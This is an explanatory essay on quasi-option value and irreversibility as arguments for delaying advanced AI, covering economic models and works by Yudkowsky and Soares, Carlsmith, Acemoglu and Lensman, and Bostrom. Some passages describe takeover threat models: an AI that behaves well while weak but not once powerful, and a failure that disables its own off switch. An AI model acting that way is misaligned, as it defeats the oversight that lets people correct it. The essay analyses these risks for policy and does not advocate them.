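# Irreversibility and quasi-option value as a reason to delay advanced AI

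## Irreversible choices when more will be learned later

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to act on later information because one has not yet taken an irreversible step. An irreversible decision is one that nobody can undo, or only at a prohibitive cost, such as felling an ancient forest or letting a species die out. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) published a closely related result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Both showed that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis is incomplete when a choice is final and the decision-maker will know more later. Economists have since applied this reasoning to tropical forests, genetically modified crops and climate policy.

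The same reasoning appears in arguments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those about to succeed them. If a developer deploys a system that turns out to be uncontrollable, there may be no way to recall it. Governments or developers could instead agree on a pause, a deliberate halt to developing or deploying more capable AI that they mean to lift later. If the pause proves to be a mistake, they can lift it, though they will have lost some time. This apparent difference in reversibility seems to favour delay even for somebody who expects the technology to turn out well. Whether it justifies delaying frontier AI depends on what the economists proved, which is narrower than the general advice to keep one's options open, and on how well AI fits their premises.

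### The forest and the ring road

Arrow and Fisher began by criticizing empirical studies of pollution damage for treating a matter of probabilities as though it were certain. They concluded that in certain important cases, uncertainty about a project's environmental costs reduces its net benefits, so an efficient policy would restrict the project somewhat. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their main illustration. An authority must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, and it cannot yet assess all the costs and benefits. Because logging is for practical purposes irreversible, the authority should reduce its estimate of the expected benefits of logging to reflect "the loss of options it entails".

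Henry's example was a proposed highway around Paris, which could be built by destroying public forests. A planner who does not know what the forests will be worth might replace each uncertain quantity with its expected value (the probability-weighted average of its possible values) and treat that average as certain. Henry proved that such a planner will choose the irreversible option more often than is optimal. The underlying result, which economists call the irreversibility effect, is that the prospect of learning more makes it optimal to commit less to an irreversible course today.

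Neither result requires risk aversion, a preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same expected value. According to Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), Burton Weisbrod introduced "option value" in 1964, and later research attributed it to risk aversion. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their own concept from his. Their decision-maker is risk-neutral, indifferent between a certain 5 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing, and still has a reason to wait. An advocate of delay who relies on the 1974 result therefore need not assume that society should be risk-averse about AI.

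### The derivation

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version of the proof. There are two periods and one tract of land. In the first period, the owner either develops the whole tract or preserves all of it. If the owner develops it, it stays developed in the second period, but if the owner preserves it, they can choose again.

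B₁(1) is the first-period benefit of developing the land, and B₁(0) is the first-period benefit of preserving it. The second-period benefits are B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ), where θ stands for whatever the owner does not yet know, such as whether a plant on the land will yield a drug. E[ ] means the expected value over the possible states of θ.

The value of developing now is

D = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

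The value of preserving now, if the owner will learn nothing before choosing again, is

N = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The value of preserving now, if the owner will learn θ before choosing again, is

L = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

N and L differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. Without learning, the owner averages each option's value across the states and then picks the option with the higher average, which gives N. With learning, the owner picks the better option in each state, and L is the average of the resulting values. Quasi-option value is L − N.

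Quasi-option value cannot be negative. In any given state, the better of developing and preserving is worth at least as much as either one. Choosing the better option in each state is therefore worth at least as much, on average, as choosing the same option in every state, which is a special case of Jensen's inequality. It is worth strictly more whenever developing would be better in some possible states and preserving would be better in others.

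D contains no maximum because an owner who has developed has no second choice to make and so cannot act on news about θ. Learning therefore raises the value of preserving but does not change the value of developing. Owners who would have preserved without the prospect of learning still do so, and some who would have developed find it better to wait. This is the irreversibility effect for an all-or-nothing choice. It corrects a common error. Fisher remarked that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply plugged in expected values.

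In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) assume that information arrives by the second period whether or not anyone develops the land, and they flag this assumption as very important. It fits their case because botanists discover a wild species' uses by studying it, and bulldozing its habitat teaches them nothing. Information about a technology's risks may arrive with time whether or not anyone scales the technology up (learning by waiting), or only as people build or use it (learning by doing). The derivation covers learning by waiting, and which kind predominates in AI is disputed.

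The assumption that the choice is all-or-nothing also matters. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when the owner can develop to any degree. Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, call the assumptions behind the result fairly strong, though not implausible as a first approximation in many real cases.

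### An example with numbers

Suppose that developing now yields a benefit of 2 in the first period. In the second period, development yields +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Preservation yields 0 in both periods. There is no discounting, and a decision-maker who waits learns which second-period payoff development would yield before making the second choice.

| Course of action | Good state (0.6) | Bad state (0.4) | Expected value |
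|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 − 12 = −10 | 3.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then develop | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Wait, learn the state, then choose | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Developing now is worth 2 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 3.2. A decision-maker who waits but learns nothing faces the same gamble a period later without the initial 2, so it is worth 1.2. That is better than the 0 from preserving permanently, so the decision-maker develops in the second period and only loses the initial 2 by waiting. With learning, the decision-maker develops in the good state and preserves in the bad one, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with and without learning, which is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8.

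Waiting is worth 6, developing now is worth 3.2, and never developing is worth 0. Starting the project today is therefore a mistake, even though it has a positive expected value and will more likely than not turn out well. An analyst who compared only "develop now" with "never develop" would wrongly recommend going ahead.

Suppose the first-period benefit is *b* instead of 2. Developing now is then worth *b* + 1.2, and waiting with learning is still worth 6, so waiting is best exactly when *b* is below 4.8, the quasi-option value. If *b* is 5, developing now gives 6.2 and waiting gives 6, so the decision-maker should go ahead, even though the step is as irreversible as before and the same information is coming. The quasi-option value is still 4.8, but the first-period benefit outweighs it. Showing that a quasi-option value exists is therefore not enough to show that anyone should wait.

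The quasi-option value of 4.8 also equals the probability of the bad state, 0.4, times the loss that a forewarned decision-maker avoids, 12, so it depends on both. If the probability were 0.1, the quasi-option value would fall to 1.2, less than the 2 lost by waiting, and developing now would be the better choice. If the probability were 0.04 but the loss were 120, the quasi-option value would again be 4.8. Two people who agree on the theory can therefore still disagree about a delay if they estimate the probability and the loss differently.

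The simple rule (wait if the benefit forgone is smaller than the quasi-option value), as Fisher and Hanemann derive it, applies when development has at least as high an expected second-period benefit as preservation. The example meets this condition, since the expected benefit is 1.2 for development and 0 for preservation. If the good and bad states were equally likely, development would have an expected second-period benefit of −1, and waiting would be best for any first-period benefit below 6. The quasi-option value would account for 5 of that threshold, and the remaining 1 would be an expected loss that even the naive analyst would count.

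Fisher and Hanemann also worked out a partly realistic case. Searchers in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco had found a wild perennial relative of corn, which breeders might use to produce a cheaper perennial crop. The plant would have been lost if somebody had developed the land first. Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation a one-in-four chance of any positive benefit and development a 90 per cent chance. Expected future benefits came to about $3.1 billion for development and about $0.76 billion for preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value was $328 million. Development today would be justified only if its current benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that sum, whereas an analyst who ignored the prospect of learning would develop for any positive margin. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation is best read as showing that the value of waiting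 can be estimated and compared with the benefits of developing now.

Estimates of quasi-option value from real choices differ greatly in size. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes work by Bulte and colleagues on tropical forest in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but the quasi-option value mattered considerably less than conventional questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa. To commit now instead of taking another year to learn more, respondents implicitly wanted compensation exceeding 75 per cent of their average total willingness to pay. The first result comes from a model of land use and the second from a small survey of stated preferences, so they hardly contradict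 each other, but they make it unsafe to assume that the value of waiting is always large or always negligible.

### Two option values

Investment theory has a related concept with a confusingly similar name, the Dixit–Pindyck option value. It is the net gain from postponing an irreversible investment and learning in the meantime, compared with investing now, or zero if postponing brings no net gain. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that with most business investments the firm cannot get its money back, but can delay spending it while waiting for news about prices, costs and markets. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory on this observation in a 1994 book.

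In the example, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 6 − 3.2 = 2.8. The quasi-option value of 4.8 measures what the information is worth to somebody who has already decided to wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value also subtracts the 2 that person gave up by waiting. If the first-period benefit is 5, the quasi-option value stays at 4.8, but the Dixit–Pindyck value drops to zero because nobody should wait.

Economists took some time to work this out. Hanemann showed in 1989 that quasi-option value is conditional on waiting, and so differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the same example, the best plan without any prospect of learning is to develop now, which is worth 3.2, while the best plan with it is to wait, which is worth 6. The prospect of learning therefore adds 2.8 to the value of the decision as a whole, but 4.8 to the value of waiting. Fisher later argued that quasi-option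 value and the Dixit–Pindyck value were formally equivalent, which would have allowed environmental economists to use the much larger literature on investment.

The two option values are not equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in Fisher's proof of equivalence and split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the value of postponing without any news, which can be negative. In the example, postponing without news is worth 1.2 − 3.2 = −2. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 4.8 gives the Dixit–Pindyck value of 2.8. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher conceded the point.

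*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) then stated the relation in general form. The quasi-option value is the value of learning conditional on preservation, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of preservation under learning. An earlier working-paper version, *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), explains how each concept changes the usual rule of going ahead whenever the net present value is positive. The net present value here is 3.2, the expected value of developing now minus the expected value of never developing. The decision-maker compares this with the quasi-option value of 4.8 plus what Traeger calls the simple option value of 1.2, which is the value of being able to develop later even if no news arrives. The sum is 6, which exceeds 3.2, so it is better to wait. The rule for the Dixit–Pindyck value is simpler, since the decision-maker postpones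 whenever that value is positive.

The widget factory example in Dixit and Pindyck's book has the same structure, with payoffs in money. The factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 now, and next year the price will move to 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now has a net present value of 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 173. The quasi-option value is 227, because a firm that committed today to building next year, whatever the price, would have a project worth 545. The loss from delaying a year offsets some of the value of learning the new price, but most of it remains.

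Which figure to use depends on the purpose. *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* favors Dixit and Pindyck's value for applied work. Traeger agrees that it is the most direct decision rule but considers the quasi-option value, taken together with the simple option value, more useful for seeing the trade-offs. The dispute over AI is mostly about those trade-offs, and the quasi-option value keeps the gain from learning separate from what is given up to obtain it. The danger of separating them is that someone may quote the 4.8 without the 2.

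Waiting also delays the benefits, which makes it less attractive to an impatient decision-maker. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing now has an expected value of 1. Waiting to learn the payoff and investing only in the good case has an expected value of 1.5, but one period later. Waiting is therefore better only if the decision-maker values a unit of benefit next period at more than two thirds of a unit today. Below that threshold, it is better to invest at once, even though waiting would reveal the payoff.

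### Irreversibility, uncertainty and usable information

Fisher later generalised the result, in a passage that Sunstein quotes. The reversible alternative has an option value when future costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty may shrink over time, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. If any of these conditions is missing, there is no option value, as the example shows.

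Without uncertainty, there is nothing to learn and the quasi-option value is zero. If everyone knows that development will yield +10, waiting is worth 10 with or without a learning period, and developing now is better because it is worth 12. If everyone knows that development will yield −12, nobody develops in either period.

If no information arrives, the decision-maker who waits still does not know the state in the second period. Waiting is then worth 1.2, the quasi-option value is zero, and the delay loses 2 with no gain in return. The OECD chapter makes the general point that delay gains nothing where nobody can resolve the ignorance. The same would be true of a pause during which no one learned anything relevant about AI risk, however serious the risk.

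Information may also be useless when it arrives. If the bad outcome were +1 instead of −12, the decision-maker would still be uncertain, development would still be irreversible, and the truth would still come out before the second period. But development would beat preservation in both states, so no news could change the choice, and waiting would be worth 6.4 with or without learning. Information matters only if it could change what somebody does and reaches them while they can still do it.

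Somebody who waits and learns benefits from the learning whether or not development is final, but waiting loses its advantage over developing if development can be undone. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, measure this advantage as the value of information after waiting in the first period minus its value after developing. When development is final, information is worth 4.8 to somebody who waited and nothing to somebody who developed, so the difference is 4.8. Now suppose that anyone can undo development free of charge. The decision-maker develops at once, collects the 2, and reverses course if the news is bad, for an expected 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. Developing without the news is worth 3.2, so information is now worth 4.8 after developing too. The difference is zero, and waiting only forfeits the 2.

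Most real choices fall somewhere in between. Sunstein suggests treating irreversibility as a continuum, based on what it costs to go back. Suppose undoing development costs *c*. Developing now and undoing it after bad news is worth 8 − 0.4*c*, so the informational advantage of waiting is 0.4*c*, the expected cost of reversal. This advantage grows from zero until *c* reaches 12, beyond which nobody would undo development and the choice is effectively irreversible. With a first-period benefit of 2, waiting is better only if undoing development would cost more than 5, so developing now can be the better choice even when it is hard to reverse.

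The premium goes to whichever option keeps the later choice open, and that option need not be inaction. In the same 1986 paper, Fisher and Hanemann considered a lake under pollution. If an authority controls the discharge now and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the pollution resume, but if it leaves the discharge alone and the ecosystem changes for good, it cannot undo the change. Here doing nothing is the irreversible choice, and the prospect of learning is a reason to act early. Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, since emissions accumulate in the atmosphere and money sunk into cutting them cannot be recovered. Applying the result to AI therefore requires identifying the reversible option, which is not necessarily the one called a pause.

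### Rules other than expected value

Every figure above comes from averaging outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Some arguments for delay use a different rule, either because nobody knows the probabilities or because the worst outcomes seem to deserve more weight than an average gives them. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means comparing each option with the best choice in each state, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets an agent give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The 1974 derivation uses none of these rules, so an argument for delay that relies on one needs its own defence.

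## The view that deployment is final and delay is not

Advocates of a pause apply this reasoning to AI systems that people might be unable to control. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can undo the loss of control over a sufficiently capable AI system.
2. Whoever imposes a pause can end it.
3. Time brings information about the risks, or protection against them.
4. Developers should therefore wait, unless waiting is very costly.

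The conclusion resembles Fisher and Hanemann's rule, with "unless waiting is very costly" replacing the comparison between the benefit forgone and the quasi-option value. The mention of protection goes beyond the 1974 result, in which waiting is worthwhile only because the decision-maker learns something. Suppose that in the earlier example nobody learns which state is true, but safety work during the first period lowers the probability of the bad state from 0.4 to 0.2. Waiting and then developing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, compared with 3.2 for developing now, so waiting is better even though the quasi-option value is zero. Much of the case for pausing AI relies on this kind of benefit, since its advocates hope that researchers will use the time to make the systems safer.

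### Only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest claims about finality. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like present methods. An online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains why they expect no second chance. Developers have to align an AI (get it to pursue the goals they intend) while it is still too weak to kill them. The alignment then has to hold once the AI is strong enough to kill them, under conditions that nobody could fully test beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Bob's good behavior while the townspeople can still overpower him would be poor evidence of what he would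 do with an army. They see the same problem in plans to have several superintelligences police one another, writing that "[w]e only get one shot at the clever scheme working."

Developers can build in ways of correcting mistakes, but a mistake can disable them. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which NASA could reprogram by radio from Earth. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They could not send another update to repair the damage, and NASA never regained contact. Similarly, an off switch on an AI system might make most errors easy to reverse, but it could not help with an error that disabled the switch. The reversal cost *c* introduced earlier may therefore be low for nearly every failure but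 unlimited for the one that matters most.

A choice can have high stakes without being irreversible in this sense. In the discussion of the post on LessWrong, a reader called a try critical if making it would probably rule out any later ones. An asteroid heading for Earth could kill everyone, but if it is still years away, people may have time to launch one deflection mission, watch it fail and launch another before it arrives. Releasing a superintelligence that can stop its makers from correcting it would be a critical try, and the asymmetry between deployment and delay depends on deployment being a try of this kind.

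Most dangers from AI are not final. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list mass unemployment, war, cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the risks, and say humanity could probably survive them. They see a "greater and more irreversible risk" in systems capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a global halt, and their paper contains a draft treaty for one, led by the United States and China.

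Scher and colleagues also place the irreversible step earlier than deployment. They argue that developers must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once one exists, somebody could cause a catastrophe just by running it. Governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which is more invasive. A system that could automate AI research might also find more efficient algorithms that make limits on hardware ineffective. The draft treaty therefore prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what training DeepSeek-R1 required.

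Option value hardly matters to someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. If building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, its expected value is negative, and even the naive analyst who ignores future learning would refuse to build it. Scher and colleagues also rely mainly on the size of the risk when they call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. The asymmetry between deployment and delay matters most to people who expect advanced AI to turn out well and would otherwise go ahead.

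### Keeping the ability to stop

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months while developers and outside experts wrote shared safety protocols. The signatories held that nobody should develop powerful systems without first being "confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. More than 134,000 people have signed the institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition has no fixed term and is "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for doing so.

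Scher and colleagues defend a halt that could last decades on the grounds that a pause can be ended. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they want governments to prepare for a long halt, which world leaders could shorten if they later judged that acceptable. If leaders planned for only five years, the problem might still be unsolved when the time ran out. Whether governments would lift a long halt once it had served its purpose is a separate factual question.

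A more modest proposal is to develop now the ability to pause, and decide later whether to use it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith considers the case for "giving ourselves the option" quite strong. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and calls this building the brakes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research similarly pairs a halt with an "off switch", the capacity to stop dangerous AI work. This would require ways to monitor advanced chips and verify that countries were keeping an agreement.

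That ability may disappear if nobody builds it in time. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability has historically fallen about threefold a year. To keep the same capability out of reach, inspectors would therefore have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips. After five years at that rate, a cluster less than half a per cent of the original size would be enough. Meanwhile, more chips would have spread around the world, some perhaps to secret state facilities. Even someone who opposes a pause today can consistently want governments to pay for monitoring, because the failure to build it could become irreversible too.

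Carlsmith roughly estimates how large a reduction in the risk from misaligned AI would justify another year's delay, in an idealised world where everyone can start and stop a slowdown at will. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, the delay would be worthwhile for somebody concerned only with the survival of civilisation if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by about 0.1 percentage points. For somebody concerned with the lifespans of people now alive, the reduction would have to be about 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve such reductions for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

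Carlsmith's comparison tests for progress, while the open letter's condition tests for confidence, so the two can conflict. If research had stalled with a substantial risk remaining, Carlsmith's comparison might favour going ahead, while the letter's signatories would still refuse. Carlsmith accordingly criticises advocates who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. The economics of quasi-option value supports comparing the marginal costs and benefits of delay, but it doesn't support a fixed standard of confidence that applies regardless of those costs, so the letter's condition needs some other justification.

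### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) formalize part of the argument in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each of many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. Each sector using the new technology at that time suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality and, with probability η, cannot switch back to the old one. A risk-neutral planner chooses the technology for each sector.

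The planner's belief μ that a disaster is coming falls for as long as none occurs, because if one were coming, it would probably have occurred by then. By Bayes's rule, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ).

Let *O* and *N* be the qualities of the old and new technologies, *g* and *h* their growth rates, and ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future. A sector produces *O* with the old technology and α*N* with the new one, where α measures how well the new one suits it. Damage in a disaster is δ*N*. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that δ is at least as large as α, so that after a disaster the planner returns to the old technology wherever possible. In the notation just given, the condition in their working-paper version (2023) is that a sector should use the new technology before a disaster only if

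α*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*) + (δ − α)*N*/(ρ − *h*)].

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The term in brackets is the present value of a stuck sector's losses, which are the output it would have produced with the old technology plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

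If η were zero, the right side would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. Even a severe disaster would be no reason to wait, since every sector could abandon the technology the moment the disaster struck. The entire delay therefore comes from the probability of being unable to switch back. The irreversibility is milder than in the forest example, because a sector can freely drop the new technology at any time before the disaster. The risk of adopting is that the sector may be unable to drop it once the disaster strikes.

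Adoption is gradual because the gain from adopting rises relative to the loss as the quality gap widens, and the expected loss shrinks as the belief μ falls. Sectors with little potential for damage meet the condition early, and the most dangerous ones do so only once a disaster has become very unlikely.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with numbers. They start μ at 20 per cent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser kinds of misuse. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05), and half the affected sectors cannot switch back (η = 0.5). Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's gross output. The discount rate is 4 per cent, the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year, and the two technologies are initially equally productive. The new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year in one case and 3.8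 per cent in the other. If no disaster occurs, their formula gives the following path.

| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Sectors using the new technology (2.6% growth) | Sectors using the new technology (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

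Full adoption takes a little over 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. The condition can be checked for year 30 with 2.6 per cent growth, when the new technology is about 20 per cent more productive. A sector that would produce 1 with the old technology then gains 0.197 a year by switching. If its potential damage is twice its output, the expected loss is 0.179 a year, and it should adopt. If the damage is three times its output, the expected loss is 0.292, and it should wait.

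The length of the delay depends heavily on how productive the new technology is at the start, relative to the old one. Because the two begin level, waiting gives up almost no output in the early years. If the new technology were already 50 per cent more productive, the same formula at 2.6 per cent growth would have about 12 per cent of sectors adopt it immediately and the last sector adopt it after about 29 years. The calibration illustrates a mechanism, and its figures of 40 or 60 years are not estimates of how long to hold back AI.

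### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

In the table, the faster-growing technology is used slightly more than the slower-growing one at year 20, because its productivity advantage emerges sooner, but much less from year 30 onward. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that after some date a higher growth rate always reduces optimal adoption, and that adoption falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate.

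They give two reasons. When a technology improves faster, the damage it does also grows faster, and a sector that cannot abandon it bears that growing damage for ever. Faster growth also means that delay forfeits a smaller share of the total benefit. With 2.6 per cent growth and a 4 per cent discount rate, a 40-year wait forfeits about 43 per cent of the new technology's discounted output. With 3.8 per cent growth it forfeits only about 8 per cent, because nearly all of the value comes later. This second reason holds only if the growth continues for centuries. At 3.8 per cent, half of the discounted value arrives more than 300 years from now, so anyone who doubts that a technology can grow so steadily for that long has grounds to doubt the result.

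The result also requires damage to grow with the technology. In their online appendix (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman consider the case where each sector's damage is a fixed amount. Faster growth then speeds up optimal adoption, and adoption is much quicker in both cases. They argue that proportional damage describes AI better, because a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands. This is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, but less clearly so for extinction, because a more capable system could not make extinction any worse.

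The appendix adds two qualifications. Faster growth again favours earlier adoption where the damage would be smaller than the sector's output. And the slow start followed by acceleration depends on the assumption that sectors differ in how much damage they might do. If they differ instead in how productive the technology makes them, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time. Adoption remains gradual under all these changes.

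Companies may have a different reason to wait when AI is progressing rapidly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which explicitly uses option value to model how companies adopt AI, describes an "AI waiting paradox" in which the expectation of better systems makes AI more attractive but can make full deployment today less attractive, because a company that commits now may be unable to incorporate later improvements. The paradox disappears if the installed system can absorb most of those improvements, or if the company learns enough by using it. The model does not involve a disaster, and the company considers only its own profits, so its willingness to wait does not guarantee that it will be cautious about harm to others.

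### What the model assumes

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that the planner learns at the same rate whether every sector uses the new technology or none does. They argue that people can recognise many potential misuses before a technology is in full use, but concede that early adoption might increase the risk or help people learn. If trying the technology in a few sectors taught the planner more, some early adoption would be worthwhile for that reason alone. The assumption is hardest to defend for loss of control. If nobody built a superintelligence for twenty years, those years without a disaster would be weak evidence that building one was safe, so the belief μ would not fall unless researchers found some other way to learn.

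The model also assumes that the new technology improves at the rate *h* even if no sector uses it, and the planner decides only where to use it. The results therefore favour slow deployment alongside continued development. They do not directly support a halt in training, which Scher and colleagues propose and the 2023 letter's signatories requested. Slow adoption does not remove the danger if a system can do irreversible harm as soon as it is trained.

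Acemoglu and Lensman first assume that a single planner makes every choice, which no government can do. They then let a private firm choose in each sector and bear only part of the damage it might cause. Firms then adopt the new technology too early. In one illustration, each firm bears the square root of the social damage, so a firm whose technology might do damage of 4 takes account of only 2. With 2.6 per cent growth, 92 per cent of sectors would have adopted the technology after thirty years, compared with an optimal 29 per cent. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy.

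This strengthens the case for regulation, though not necessarily for a general pause. A separate tax for each sector would restore the optimal path, but a regulator would need very detailed information to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date, with free choice elsewhere. They prove that, if no firm bears the full social damage and the sectors are otherwise alike, some ban of this kind is better than no regulation.

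The model is harder to apply to rival states because no regulator stands above them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyses a race to superintelligence between a leading state and a lagging one. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, because a smaller estimated harm from losing control is then enough to deter both states. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would succeed. A planner's reason to wait can therefore still apply to rivals under some conditions, but the planner's solution does not show that those conditions hold.

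The model changes most when the disaster is extinction. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economy, a disaster does not harm sectors that keep the old technology, but a superintelligence that escaped control would also harm sectors that had never adopted it. If a single adopter exposes everyone, holding back the other sectors protects nobody. The planner then has to choose between no adoption and full adoption, and the only remaining question is when the whole economy should switch.

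The answer depends on how bad the planner considers extinction to be. If it counts only as the loss of all future output, the lowest damage in the calibration, faster progress favours earlier adoption. With the other numbers unchanged, the whole economy should switch after about 18 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent, and after about 9 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Most people who worry about extinction regard it as far worse than lost output. With damage of 500 times output and 2.6 per cent growth, the wait would be about 120 years. The wait eventually ends unless the damage is infinite, because the probability the planner assigns to the disaster keeps falling towards zero. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the trade-off between consumption and damage may be different for existential risks, and that the planner's degree of risk aversion, which they set to zero, matters a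 great deal.

Finally, the old technology in the model grows at a steady 2 per cent a year and is perfectly safe, so a planner who waits loses some output but exposes nobody to danger. Carlsmith's estimate drops the assumption of safety by counting the deaths and other existential risks that continue during a delay.

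## The view that waiting also causes losses that cannot be undone

If advanced AI would have saved people who die during a pause, their deaths are an irreversible loss caused by waiting, even if governments later lift the pause. In that case, advocates of delay can no longer argue that only deployment is irreversible.

In the earlier numerical example, suppose that each person affected has a probability *d* of dying before the second period if the decision-maker waits, and that developing now would prevent those deaths. Good news then benefits only the survivors, so waiting with learning is worth 6(1 − *d*) instead of 6. This is still more than the 3.2 from developing now unless *d* is above about 47 per cent.

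Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the fullest case that the losses from delay are large. Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, does not assume that the danger from AI is small. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

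### Surgery rather than Russian roulette

Some critics of AI companies compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a player who refuses to pull the trigger stays safe. Bostrom instead compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient faces a small but growing daily risk of death. The operation carries a large immediate risk, but a patient who survives it gains years of better health. Whether and when to operate depends partly on how dangerous the untreated disease is and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

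The simplest of Bostrom's models compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy whenever

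(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also denied, in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that the sum shows a 97 per cent risk to be acceptable. It shows only that launching gives people more expected years of life than never launching.

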